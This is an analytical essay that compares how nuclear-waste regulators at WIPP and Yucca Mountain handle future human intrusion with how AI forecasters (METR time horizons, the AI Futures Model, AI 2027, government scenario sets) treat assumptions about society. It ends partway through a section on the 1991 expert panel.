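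EPA chose an approach between the two. It defined a "reasonably maximally exposed individual", an adult who lives above the most contaminated groundwater outside the controlled area. This person eats and lives as people in the nearby town of Amargosa Valley do now, and drinks two litres of local well water a day. DOE may not assume changes in society, human biology or knowledge, so it cannot assume a future cure for cancer. Like the Academy, EPA used present habits to make the calculation possible, without expecting such a person to live there in 100,000 years.

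The borehole scenario is just as specific. The Academy's committee suggested assuming that a crew using current technology drills a single hole through a waste canister to the aquifer below, then fails to plug it properly. EPA adopted much of this. DOE must find the earliest time at which a canister would be corroded enough for drillers to go through it without noticing, and assume that the intrusion happens then. In its 2008 licence application, DOE put that time at about 200,000 years after closure. EPA (2008) sets dose limits for both this case and the undisturbed repository.

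The test leaves out the waste that drillers would bring up the hole and the dose to the drillers. The committee argued that anyone who breaks into a concentrated store of dangerous material takes an unavoidable risk, and that this risk is little help in judging whether one site or design is better than another. It wanted to know whether the damaged repository would still protect everyone else. At WIPP, the waste that comes up with the drill is the largest part of the calculated release. The two repositories' results for human intrusion therefore measure different things, and a regulator could infer little about one repository from a good result at the other.

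The committee also left out deliberate intrusion, reasoning that it would be presumptuous to protect future societies from their own conscious decisions. It admitted that such intrusion might be likely, because spent fuel contains a lot of usable energy.

Most other countries take an approach closer to Yucca Mountain's than to WIPP's. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations many regulators follow, also considers the probability of future human actions unpredictable and recommends stylised scenarios as a test of resilience. In Sweden, SKB calculated doses to a crew that drills into a canister and to a family that later farms the contaminated ground, but left those doses out of its total risk. Under Finland's rules, assessors may assume present-day habits and diets, and are expected to consider a borehole that hits a canister. WIPP is unusual because its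 assessment combines a prescribed drilling rate and the physics in a single probability curve.

### What an unchanging society can and cannot tell a regulator

The main advantage of the future-states assumption is that it replaces claims about the distant future, such as how people will drill in the year 7000, with claims about the present, which people can check. When critics of WIPP raised the possibility of drilling with compressed air, DOE searched the well records for the New Mexico part of the basin. In 3,349 files, it found seven boreholes that might have been drilled with air through the salt at the repository's depth, including doubtful cases it counted to be cautious. EPA decided that DOE did not have to model air drilling.

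Even so, one of DOE's reasons for the assumption was that drillers in the local potash-mining area must use saturated brine when they drill through the salt. The assumption therefore also holds a present-day drilling regulation constant for 10,000 years.

The assumption of unchanged technology failed within a generation in drilling, the industry that matters most to the assessment's result. The 1996 application described horizontal drilling as uncommon in the basin because of its cost. In the year to August 2023, all 29 wells completed in the area around WIPP had horizontal sections. These sections lie roughly three kilometres down, far below the waste, so the change may have little effect on what happens when a drill passes through the repository.

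The rule also keeps the review manageable. Without it, DOE could have argued that future drillers will detect radiation before they reach the waste, and opponents could have imagined ever more destructive machines. EPA would have had no way to judge between these claims. When EPA reviewed the 2004 application, it received no public comments on whether DOE still complied with the assumption. People may have accepted the assumption, or they may only have seen little point in contesting a rule that was already final.

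The cost is that the result no longer gives the overall probability of a release. If *s* stands for one way society might develop, the overall probability of a release larger than *R* is

*P*(*R*) = Σ *P*(*s*) *P*(*R* | *s*)

where the sum covers all possible societies. A WIPP assessment calculates *P*(*R* | *s*) for one prescribed society, which is today's, with its drilling averaged over the past century. The probability that society will stay like this for 10,000 years is practically zero. To get from the calculated term to the whole sum, EPA would need the probabilities of all the other societies, which is what the Academy concluded nobody could estimate.

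EPA also cannot assume that the prescribed society is a worst case. Some of its features probably make the calculated releases too high, because people keep drilling for 10,000 years, never run out of things to drill for and never learn to detect the waste. Others probably make them too low, since nobody digs the waste up deliberately or builds anything underground. There is no agreed way to combine these errors, so the direction of the total error is unknown.

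WIPP's limit of one chance in 1,000 for a very large release assumes that people keep drilling at the past century's average rate, with today's methods, and do nothing more damaging to the site. Without those assumptions, it is easy to misread as an unconditional statement about the next 10,000 years. A conditional forecast of AI progress, such as one that assumes unchanged policy, becomes misleading in the same way when someone repeats the number without the condition. If the condition also holds constant something that is growing fast, such as spending on computing, the forecast can be out of date by the time anyone uses it.

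Recertification every five years limits this problem at WIPP for now, because each application updates the assumptions about society. But recertification ends once DOE has filled, sealed and decommissioned the repository, so the last application will fix those assumptions for the rest of the 10,000 years.

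## How AI forecasters build scenarios

AI forecasts depend on what governments, investors and the public do, so every forecaster makes some assumption about this, openly or not. No regulator prescribes a future society for them to assume, and their assumptions vary with their methods. Some forecasters extend a measured trend, some simulate how AI might speed up its own development, and others write one detailed story or several contrasting ones.

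### Extending a measured trend

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of them. A task's length is the average time taken by those who succeed. An AI system then attempts each task six times. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a curve to the results, and that the system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

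If *t* is the time a person needs, *h* the time horizon and *b* a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

If we set *b* = 1 for simplicity, a system with a two-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not the AI's working time, which is usually much shorter than a person's. The people in METR's tests start each task without prior context, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new contractor than for an employee who knows the project.

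Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the time horizon of AI models doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025.

To turn this into a forecast, the forecaster extends the line. A horizon of *h*₀ that doubles every *d* months becomes *h*₀ × 2^(*m*/*d*) after *m* months. A 27-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would reach about 2,700 hours in two years, or 16 months of full-time work. But METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days when measured since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. At the 196-day rate, the horizon would reach only about 360 hours in two years, or nine weeks of work. The forecaster has to choose a period, which involves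 the same trade-off as averaging WIPP's drilling rate.

The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks that would take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of these human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The time horizons were much less certain, and one plausible systematic error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

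Equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Even a forecast for the same year can be hard to judge. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to the January forecast, but it had changed the tasks in between because the old ones could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

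The larger doubt is whether success on these tasks carries over to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. Its reconstruction of the trend gives an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and would put that estimate at about 12 minutes. Part of the gap may come from Naam's method, which converts a general index of AI ability into METR's units, but a conversion error would have to be very large to explain all of it.

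The calculation does not include policy or investment. Anyone who extends the curve assumes that whatever has driven it will continue, including rapid growth in spending on computing power. METR defends the exponential curve because it fits the past better than the alternatives METR tried, and because METR has seen no sign of a slowdown. These are good reasons to describe past progress as exponential, but they don't establish which conditions must hold for the trend to continue.

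### Simulating AI that speeds up AI research

Shortages of chips, money or electricity would slow a trend in AI progress, and AI systems that do AI research would speed it up. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has built a model that includes both effects.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) centers on effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a system with the efficiency of the software. Software efficiency doubles when the same result takes half as much computing power. The model uses the research staff, the computing power available for experiments, and the help that existing AI systems give to calculate how fast software improves. Better software produces more capable AI, which then helps more with the research.

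The simulation passes through three stages:

- In the first, AI takes over coding. It ends with an Automated Coder, a system so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.
- In the second, AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments. It ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes the company's human researchers unnecessary.
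- In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers. Progress may then accelerate within months, or it may stall until more computing power arrives.

The modellers run the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, as at WIPP, but they get those values differently. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its values rest on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". The forecasters then adjust the output by judgment. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, made the median date about a year and a half later, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

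The first version used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. This was awkward, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two alternatives, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They also published a simple version of the uplift method. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so the time until an Automated Coder arrives is

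*d* × log₂[(*u*ₐ − 1) / (*u*₀ − 1)]

where *u*₀ is today's uplift, *u*ₐ is the uplift an Automated Coder would give, and *d* is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's estimates were 2, 20 and five months. The ratio is 19, which takes 4.2 doublings or 21 months, and so gives May 2028.

Today's uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated an average uplift of 4 from their own impressions. If today's uplift were 1.2 instead of 2, the same formula would give May 2029, and 1.04 would give spring 2030.

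All three methods of estimating what an Automated Coder needs gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. But the methods share the rest of the model, so their agreement is little evidence against errors there. The forecasters' median dates for an Automated Coder differed by more than two years: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

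Three months later they changed their minds. METR had investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three.

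The forecasters responded by keeping only the simulated histories that match a 1.7-fold speed-up. In half of these, a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives by February 2027. Most of their simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

Filtering the simulations is a reasonable way to use new evidence, but the simulated histories that remain come from the far edge of the model's range, where the result depends heavily on guesses about extreme values. The evidence behind the change is also hard to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. EPA could run WIPP's models with its own inputs to see whether the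 plant still passed. Anyone can change the settings of the AI Futures Model on its website, but outsiders cannot examine the observation that changed the forecast most.

Simpler models can give quite different dates. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032, if computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates. It was published in February, before METR's Anthropic study. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts that the study strongly supports earlier dates for automated research, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit what happens after research is automated.

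The AI Futures Project states its main assumption about society. Its August forecasts are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, and its November forecasts assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". The model partly covers investment, which allows growth in computing power to slow.

### Telling one detailed story

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. Its AI systems take over coding and then research, and during 2027 they become superintelligent. The authors wrote the story forward from the present, asking at each step what would probably happen next, and drew on trend extrapolations, supporting models, expert comments and role-playing exercises.

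Governments, rival companies and the public all act in AI 2027, so the scenario does not hold society constant. It gives one guess about each reaction until a late decision splits the story into two endings. OpenBrain, the fictional leading AI company, races on in one and slows down in the other.

Unlike a scenario at WIPP, *AI 2027* describes a single course of events. A story with 50 independent details, each 90% likely, has about a 0.5% chance of being right in all of them, so whether everything in it happens is a poor test of the story. Writing a single story helps by forcing the writer to make events fit together, and it lets a reader see how a chip shortage or a spy scandal would affect everything else. *AI 2027* also includes many specific predictions that people can now check.

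In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures were moving at roughly 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. They averaged by category to get 65%, but averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They raised their estimate to about 75% in July 2026, and to between 70% and 90% in August.

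If events move at 65% of the pace in AI 2027, the scenario's leap from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. On a different measure, the forecasters found in November that, if METR is right about Anthropic, AI was already speeding up research as much as the scenario had it doing five months later. The scenario put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, but the AI Futures Project now thinks the leading American companies are within about two months of one another.

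Outside reviews of the story are mixed. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch studied the models behind it before it came out and expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. They thought the story far-fetched then, but a year later they found many of its predictions "scarily close" to reality. Naam is more critical and calculates that the tasks in *AI 2027* are more than a hundred times as long as those in OpenAI's and Google's internal data. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most other forecasters, by contrast, had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months.

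*AI 2027* has thus done well for a forecast that many people dismissed, although it has mostly predicted developments earlier than they happened. So far we can check only the part of the scenario in which AI improves roughly along existing trends, not the rapid takeoff and surrounding political crisis that made it famous.

### Writing a set of contrasting stories

Governments usually prefer several scenarios to one. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the UK's Government Office for Science in 2026, set out five, grouped by whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates rapidly. The full report, *AI 2030 Scenarios*, calls them Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off.

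Forecasters start with a list of "critical uncertainties", which resembles a very short catalogue of FEPs. The list includes how controllable AI will be, how widely people will use it, how it will affect jobs, and how far countries will cooperate. The forecasters give each scenario its own combination of answers and describe the resulting world. Policy and public reaction are therefore fixed within a scenario but vary across the set, and readers can see the assumptions.

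The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, follows a similar plan in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026), but concentrates more narrowly on the progress of AI itself. It used expert advice and its own indicators of AI capability to produce four scenarios, ranging from stalled to accelerated progress. CFG, a European think tank, started a similar project from 25 parameters that might shape AI's path.

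These sets cover only a few of the possible combinations. If each of the four British uncertainties above had just two answers, they would combine with the three rates of progress in 48 ways, but the report describes only five. Tierney's method for WIPP would require all 48, each with a probability. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes the British scenarios as a way to make policy more robust, and the office said of an earlier set that its scenarios "are not predictions". The British scenarios work like SKB's "what if" cases. A minister can use them to ask whether a retraining scheme would still work under Take-Off without agreeing how likely Take-Off is, but cannot use them to decide how much to spend on preparing for it.

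### A repository-style register for one AI forecast

Repository assessments document their reasons for leaving things out more thoroughly than any of the four methods does. The table below applies the repository procedure to the forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in 2027. The table is an illustration made for this comparison, and the AI Futures Project has not published or endorsed it. It excludes drivers on the same grounds as WIPP, except that the probability threshold is an arbitrary 1% chance that the driver will matter by the end of 2027.

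| Driver | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power and investment | Kept | Experiments need chips, and spending on them may grow more slowly. |
| Better algorithms | Kept | Software accounts for most of the progress in most runs of the AI Futures Model. |
| Automated research | Kept | New evidence about it was the main reason the forecast moved to 2027. |
| Training data | Kept | A shortage could delay progress, and the December 2025 model did not treat it separately. |
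| Automated chip-making | Left out: low consequence | New factories would take too long to affect a date in 2027. |
| Regulation or another deliberate slowdown | Left out: by rule | The forecast assumes that there will be no substantial slowdown. |
| War | Kept | A war over Taiwan could interrupt chip supplies, and its chance is not clearly below 1%. |
| Public opposition | Kept in part | Local campaigns can delay data centres. Opposition that leads to a general slowdown falls under the rule above. |

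The exercise takes little time and shows a few things that a single date doesn't show. The forecast excludes regulation because of a rule, so the exclusion is no evidence that regulation is unlikely or unimportant. DOE's screening record had the same weakness where it relied on EPA's rules. The forecast includes only some of the effects of public opposition, so two people could accept the forecast and still disagree about what it covers. The list is also plainly incomplete, since a forecaster would still have to decide whether to include a serious AI accident or the theft of a leading model.

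The next step, multiplying the probabilities, is harder to copy. Analysts at WIPP could multiply the chance of a borehole by the chance that it strikes brine, because the position of a brine pocket does not depend on how many people drill. But the drivers of AI progress affect one another. A war might cut the supply of chips and also lead governments to spend far more on AI. Faster automated research might attract investment and provoke regulation. A forecaster who gave each driver its own probability and multiplied them would wrongly treat the drivers as independent.

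### Why society cannot be held constant

EPA could tell DOE to leave out unpredictable social changes and still learn something about WIPP, because those changes don't affect how fast the salt closes around the drums. In an AI forecast, assuming an unchanging society would leave out one of the causes of the result. Investors pay for the chips, laws determine what companies may build and sell, and customers' reactions determine how much money companies have for the next model.

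It is unclear what "constant" would mean. If spending stayed at its present level, the growth in computing power that has driven much of AI's progress would mostly stop. If spending instead kept growing at its present rate, society would change enormously. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing about fourfold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of today's world economy, around the end of 2031.

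This matters less for short-term forecasts. Companies have already ordered the chips and started building the data centres they will use next year, so forecasters can treat much of next year's computing power as given, but they can't do the same for 2035.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. The November update that put a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 also calls for companies to pause or slow development, followed by an international agreement. If governments and companies took this advice, the forecast would have helped prevent the event it predicted. It could also hasten the event if an investor or a general read it and decided to hurry. It is difficult to show that any published forecast has had either effect, because many other things influence these decisions. A repository assessment can also change its subject, for example when a poor result leads the builder to redesign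 the canister. But the builder can then assess the new design, and after the repository closes, publishing an assessment will not change how fast copper corrodes.

The nearest equivalent to EPA's rule is a conditional forecast, such as one that assumes no slowdown in AI development. This lets people debate the technology without first agreeing about politics. If development continues without a slowdown and no Superhuman AI Researcher appears in 2027, the forecasters will have been wrong about the technology and cannot attribute the error to regulation.

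"Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown" could mean imagining that governments are unable to act, or considering only the futures in which they could act but did not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that governments would step in 40% of the time if progress were fast but only 10% of the time if it were slow. Under the first reading, the chance of fast progress remains 50%. Under the second, it falls to 40% (0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9)), because governments are more likely to step in when progress is fast. At WIPP, the two readings of an assumption of no drilling give practically the same answer, because people's decisions to drill do not depend on how the salt behaves.

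A conditional forecast also leaves out how likely its condition is. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. If the chance of a slowdown is 20%, the overall probability is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 50%. If the chance of a slowdown is 60%, the overall probability is 30%. A government deciding whether to impose the slowdown can use the two conditional figures. A pension fund or a school system, which has no influence over that decision, needs the overall probability, so somebody has to forecast whether the government will impose the slowdown.

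## The panel that forecast 10,000 years of society

Before EPA told assessors to hold society constant, the Department of Energy (DOE) tried to forecast how it would change. In 1990 Sandia National Laboratories, which carried out WIPP's performance assessment, asked 16 experts what societies might exist near the repository over the next 10,000 years and how likely those societies were to break into it without knowing what was there. *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) describes the exercise and reprints the experts' papers.

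Sandia needed the answers to design markers that would warn future people away and to supply the performance assessment with probabilities. DOE was then following a 1985 EPA standard. A federal appeals court had struck down the relevant part in 1987, but DOE and New Mexico had agreed to keep using it until EPA issued a new one. Under the standard's guidance, DOE never had to assume more than 30 boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years at a site like WIPP, and it could assume fewer if it showed that markers would deter drillers.

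Hora and colleagues argue that analysts cannot avoid expert judgment, because somebody always has to choose the models and the data. Analysts can only decide whether to collect that judgment openly or leave it implicit.

### Choosing and training the experts

Sandia's staff contacted professional societies, government agencies, journal editors and public interest groups, and sent 71 letters asking for names. They received 126 nominations, and 70 of the nominees wrote back in time to say they were interested. Three professors from outside Sandia then rated the candidates on expertise, reputation, impartiality and lack of a personal stake. One of them, the decision analyst Stephen Hora, later questioned some of the teams and co-wrote the report. Each professor set a cutoff, and the committee kept the 16 candidates whom at least two professors had rated above their cutoffs.

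The panel's 16 members, all men, included physicists, lawyers, a sociologist, a historian, a resource economist, an environmental lawyer from the Natural Resources Defense Council, and an astrophysicist who also wrote science fiction. The committee sorted them into four teams that mixed disciplines and were grouped roughly by location so that members could meet. Only one member of the "Boston" team worked at a Boston institution.

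The experts first spent three days on briefings, training in how to express beliefs as probabilities, and a tour of WIPP. Over the next two months, each expert worked for about two weeks, and each team wrote a paper. At a second meeting, Hora or Detlof von Winterfeldt, another decision analyst, questioned each team and recorded its probabilities. Sandia then sent the results back to the experts for correction. Sandia let the experts consider any kind of intrusion, although EPA's standard treated exploratory drilling as the worst case DOE had to analyse.

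### Boston: working backwards, and telling stories

The Boston team started with what could physically breach the repository: boring, excavation, seeping water or an explosion. It then worked backward to the activities that might cause each one and the social conditions that might encourage those activities. This gave 21 likely combinations, which the team called "generic" futures because many different societies could produce the same breach.

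The team also wrote ten "point" futures, short stories too detailed to come true as written. In one, New Mexico secedes and joins Mexico, the records disappear, and treasure hunters take the warning signs as proof that they have found the right place. In another, a feminist mining company in 2091 dismisses the warnings because nearly all of WIPP's planners were middle-aged or older white men. In a third, people in 2991 can no longer read because computers talk to them.

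The stories are deliberately outlandish, but they raise practical questions for anyone designing a marker. Could it use sound? Would thieves steal the stones to use as decoration? Should the planners consult people unlike themselves, and leave a record that they did?

The team based its probabilities on five factors: technology, population, the price of materials, local industry, and what people remember about WIPP. Remembering WIPP sometimes makes digging more likely. The team judged that archaeologists would be 50 times as likely to dig if WIPP survived as a myth as they would be if everyone had forgotten it, because a legend would attract them.

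The members disagreed about how long accurate knowledge of WIPP would last. They gave probabilities of 0.85, 0, 0.2 and 0.2 that a technologically advanced society 3,000 to 10,000 years from now would still know exactly what WIPP is. The calculation used the average, 0.3125, which is not close to either the highest or the lowest estimate.

### Southwest: politics and technology

The Southwest team drew a tree of possible futures. At the first branch, the United States either keeps control of the WIPP area for 10,000 years or loses it. At the second, technology keeps advancing, declines for good, or follows a "seesaw" in which people lose technology and later regain it. The team then estimated the chance of a break-in on each path.

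It gave continued American control a probability of only 0.001, so nearly all the risk lies on the other side of the tree:

| Pattern of technology, after a change of political control | Probability of the pattern | Chance of intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Steady increase | 0.475 | 0.020 |
| Steady decline | 0.0875 | 0.113 |
| Seesaw | 0.4375 | 0.138 |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives about 0.08. Three quarters of that comes from the seesaw future, in which people forget WIPP while their technology declines and then learn to drill again. If technology only advances, people would probably detect the waste before drilling into it. The team also gave at least a 95% chance that such a society could make the waste harmless.

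The political branch hardly affects the total, because the team was almost certain that the United States would lose control and so gave little weight to what happens if it keeps control.

### Washington A: four ways of using resources

Washington A, the first of two Washington teams, based its futures on society's demand for raw materials. In "continuity", population and consumption keep growing as they have. In "radical increase", people extract far more resources. "Discontinuity" follows a major war or political upheaval. In the "steady state", people recycle, population stops growing, and there is little reason to drill.

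Two of the four members gave the steady state a 0.5 chance, while one gave it only 0.1. All four put the chance of intrusion at 0.1 in a steady state and 0.85 after a discontinuity, so the forecast depends heavily on what future people will value. Hora and colleagues call this exceedingly difficult to assess.

The team had little faith in records because, even if they survive, people may lose track of them, be unable to read them, ignore them, or fail to see that a dam or tunnel nearby could affect the waste. Three members expected that, if present trends continued, the chance of guards still protecting the site would halve every 25 years, falling below 1% after two centuries. The fourth thought the chance would still be 90% by then and fall to zero only after 2,000 years.

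### Washington B: combining factors

The Washington B team chose four factors: wealth and technology, government control, climate, and resource prices. It then considered every combination of their levels, much as Tierney combined events for WIPP. For the first 200 years, the team used three levels of wealth, two of control, three of climate and two of prices, or 36 combinations. It also considered nuclear war, pandemics, meteorites and an attack by extraterrestrials, but judged each too unlikely to affect the total much.

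Its calculation for gas drilling is simple enough to follow in full. The team gave a 0.7 chance that resource prices would rise substantially in the first 200 years. It put the chance that anyone would want to drill at 0.4 if prices rose and 0.2 if they did not:

(0.4)(0.7) + (0.2)(0.3) = 0.34

Drilling at WIPP also requires the government to have lost effective control of the site, which the team gave a 0.2 chance:

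0.34 × 0.2 = 0.068

The chance of no drilling is therefore 0.932. Hora and colleagues use this figure in some places but mistakenly use 0.728 in others. The mistaken figure equals 1 − 0.34 × 0.8, so somebody probably multiplied 0.34 by the chance that control would hold instead of the chance that it would fail. As a result, they print an expected 0.544 boreholes per square mile for this period, four times the 0.136 that the team's inputs give.

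The calculation for the years 200 to 500 also uses the 0.728, and it wrongly keeps the 0.2 chance of failed control, although the team's figure for the period after year 200 was 0.67. Correcting both errors raises the team's overall chance of drilling into the waste from 0.010 to about 0.024, still the lowest of the four teams' drilling figures.

The largest discrepancy is in the estimate for archaeologists and other scientists. The team gave a one-third chance that the government would prevent them from digging after year 200. If the government didn't, the team expected between 0.5 and 2 attempts per 1,000 years, each with a 1% to 5% chance of reaching the waste. Together, these estimates imply roughly a 20% chance of at least one success over 9,800 years, but the summary table lists 3%.

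### The chance of a break-in

Hora and colleagues converted the teams' answers into approximate probabilities of at least one intrusion in 10,000 years. DOE could use fewer than half of these probabilities, because EPA's standard let it leave out any intrusion more severe than drilling and some of the other activities would release nothing.

| Team | Kind of intrusion | Chance of at least one | Could DOE use it? |
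|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Oil and gas drilling | 0.037 | Yes |
| Boston | Injection wells, three members | 0.290, 0.011, 0.823 | Yes, with doubts |
| Boston | Archaeology | 0.032 | No, may be worse than drilling |
| Boston | Enlarging WIPP | 0.492 | No, not inadvertent |
| Boston | Underground weapons tests | 0.097 | No, may be worse than drilling |
| Boston | Dams | 0.990 | No, no release |
| Southwest | Drilling and excavation | 0.069 | Yes |
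| Southwest | Mining | 0.009 | No, may be worse than drilling |
| Washington A | Resource exploration and extraction | 0.202 | Yes |
| Washington A | Machine intrusion and tunnelling | 0.158 | No, may be worse than drilling |
| Washington A | Indirect effects | 0.031 | No, no release |
| Washington B | Oil and gas drilling | 0.010 | Yes |
| Washington B | Water wells | 0.0008 at most | Yes |
| Washington B | Archaeology and science | 0.030 | No, may be worse than drilling |
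| Washington B | Weather modification | 0.095 | No, no release |

The usable figures for drilling and resource extraction range from 0.010 to 0.202, a twentyfold spread. The three for injection wells, which pump industrial waste underground, differ by a factor of about 75. The sessions with the Boston team had not produced enough information to work out a rate for these wells, so the study's organisers asked for it by post. Three members replied without giving reasons, and the fourth was travelling. For a heavily industrialised area more than 3,000 years from now, one member expected 0.01 wells per square mile per 1,000 years and another expected 10. Hora and colleagues trusted these answers less than the team's other answers.

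The forecasts differ partly because the teams answered different questions. Southwest combined drilling with excavation, and Washington A combined all resource extraction. The "near future" lasted 200 years for the Washington teams, 300 for Boston and 400 for Southwest, and did not always start at the same point. To get a single number for 10,000 years, Hora and colleagues treated intrusions in the near and far future as independent, mainly because this gives a middle value.

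The teams also differed over what counts as inadvertent intrusion. The Boston team included intrusion by people who know about the waste and are reckless, as long as they mean no harm. Hora and colleagues point out that intrusion by people who know about WIPP is not strictly inadvertent.

The size of the target may matter even more. Boston and Washington B estimated how many boreholes would be drilled per square mile. Hora and colleagues counted only those that would hit the waste, which occupies about a fifth of the repository's area. Southwest and Washington A estimated the chance of an intrusion directly. If their estimates were for a hole anywhere in the repository, the comparable figure for Boston would be about 16%, close to Washington A's, instead of 3.7%.

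Hora and colleagues therefore did not try to merge the teams' answers into one probability. They also chose not to add up the different kinds of intrusion, since a dam and a borehole would have very different consequences.

### How much depends on when drilling stops

Boston and Washington B gave low figures for drilling mainly because they expected it to end. Boston adjusted the historical rate of 83 boreholes per square mile per 10,000 years for prices and memory, which brought the average down to about 29. It applied this rate for only 300 years and assumed no oil or gas drilling after that. The expected number of boreholes into the waste was then 0.038, which gives the 3.7% chance of at least one. If drilling continued at the reduced rate for 9,900 years, the chance would be about 71%.

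In its paper, reprinted by Hora and colleagues, the Boston team argued that exploration was becoming less profitable, that other fuels were nearly competitive, and that drilling for oil and gas would essentially stop by the end of the 21st century. The team also thought a civilisation recovering from a collapse would not resume drilling, because too little oil and gas would be left to make it worthwhile.

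These arguments are sensible, and nobody can test the forecast yet because the period it covers begins a century after WIPP closes. But the team also expected returns on exploration to keep falling rapidly, which is hard to reconcile with the recent oil boom in the Delaware Basin.

EPA's later rule instead assumes that drilling never stops, which makes at least one borehole into the waste almost certain. On this point, replacing the forecast with a rule made the test much harder for WIPP to pass.

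### Intuition against arithmetic

Each member of two teams gave an overall probability before working through the details. Hora and colleagues then compared these probabilities with the results of the members' own detailed estimates.

| Team and member | Intuitive median | Calculated median |
|---|---|---|
| Southwest, A | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Southwest, B | 0.085 | 0.046 |
| Southwest, C | 0.041 | 0.041 |
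| Southwest, D | 0.20 | 0.222 |
| Washington A, A | 0.30–0.50 | 0.37 |
| Washington A, B | almost 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Washington A, C | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Washington A, D | 0.07 | 0.70 |

The Southwest results agree well, but this is weak evidence that either method is right. The team had already drawn its tree and tried out numbers on it, as Hora and colleagues acknowledge, so its "intuitive" answers were partly calculated. The members were also very unsure of these answers. Member D thought the true probability might be as low as 0.01 or as high as 0.80.

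Member D of Washington A first answered 0.07, but his detailed estimates came to 0.70. The numbers differ because he first assumed that society could keep guards at the site for a long time, and then assumed for the detailed estimates that there would be none. Both conditional forecasts may be reasonable, but a reader who saw only one would badly misunderstand him.

### Technology and autonomous machines

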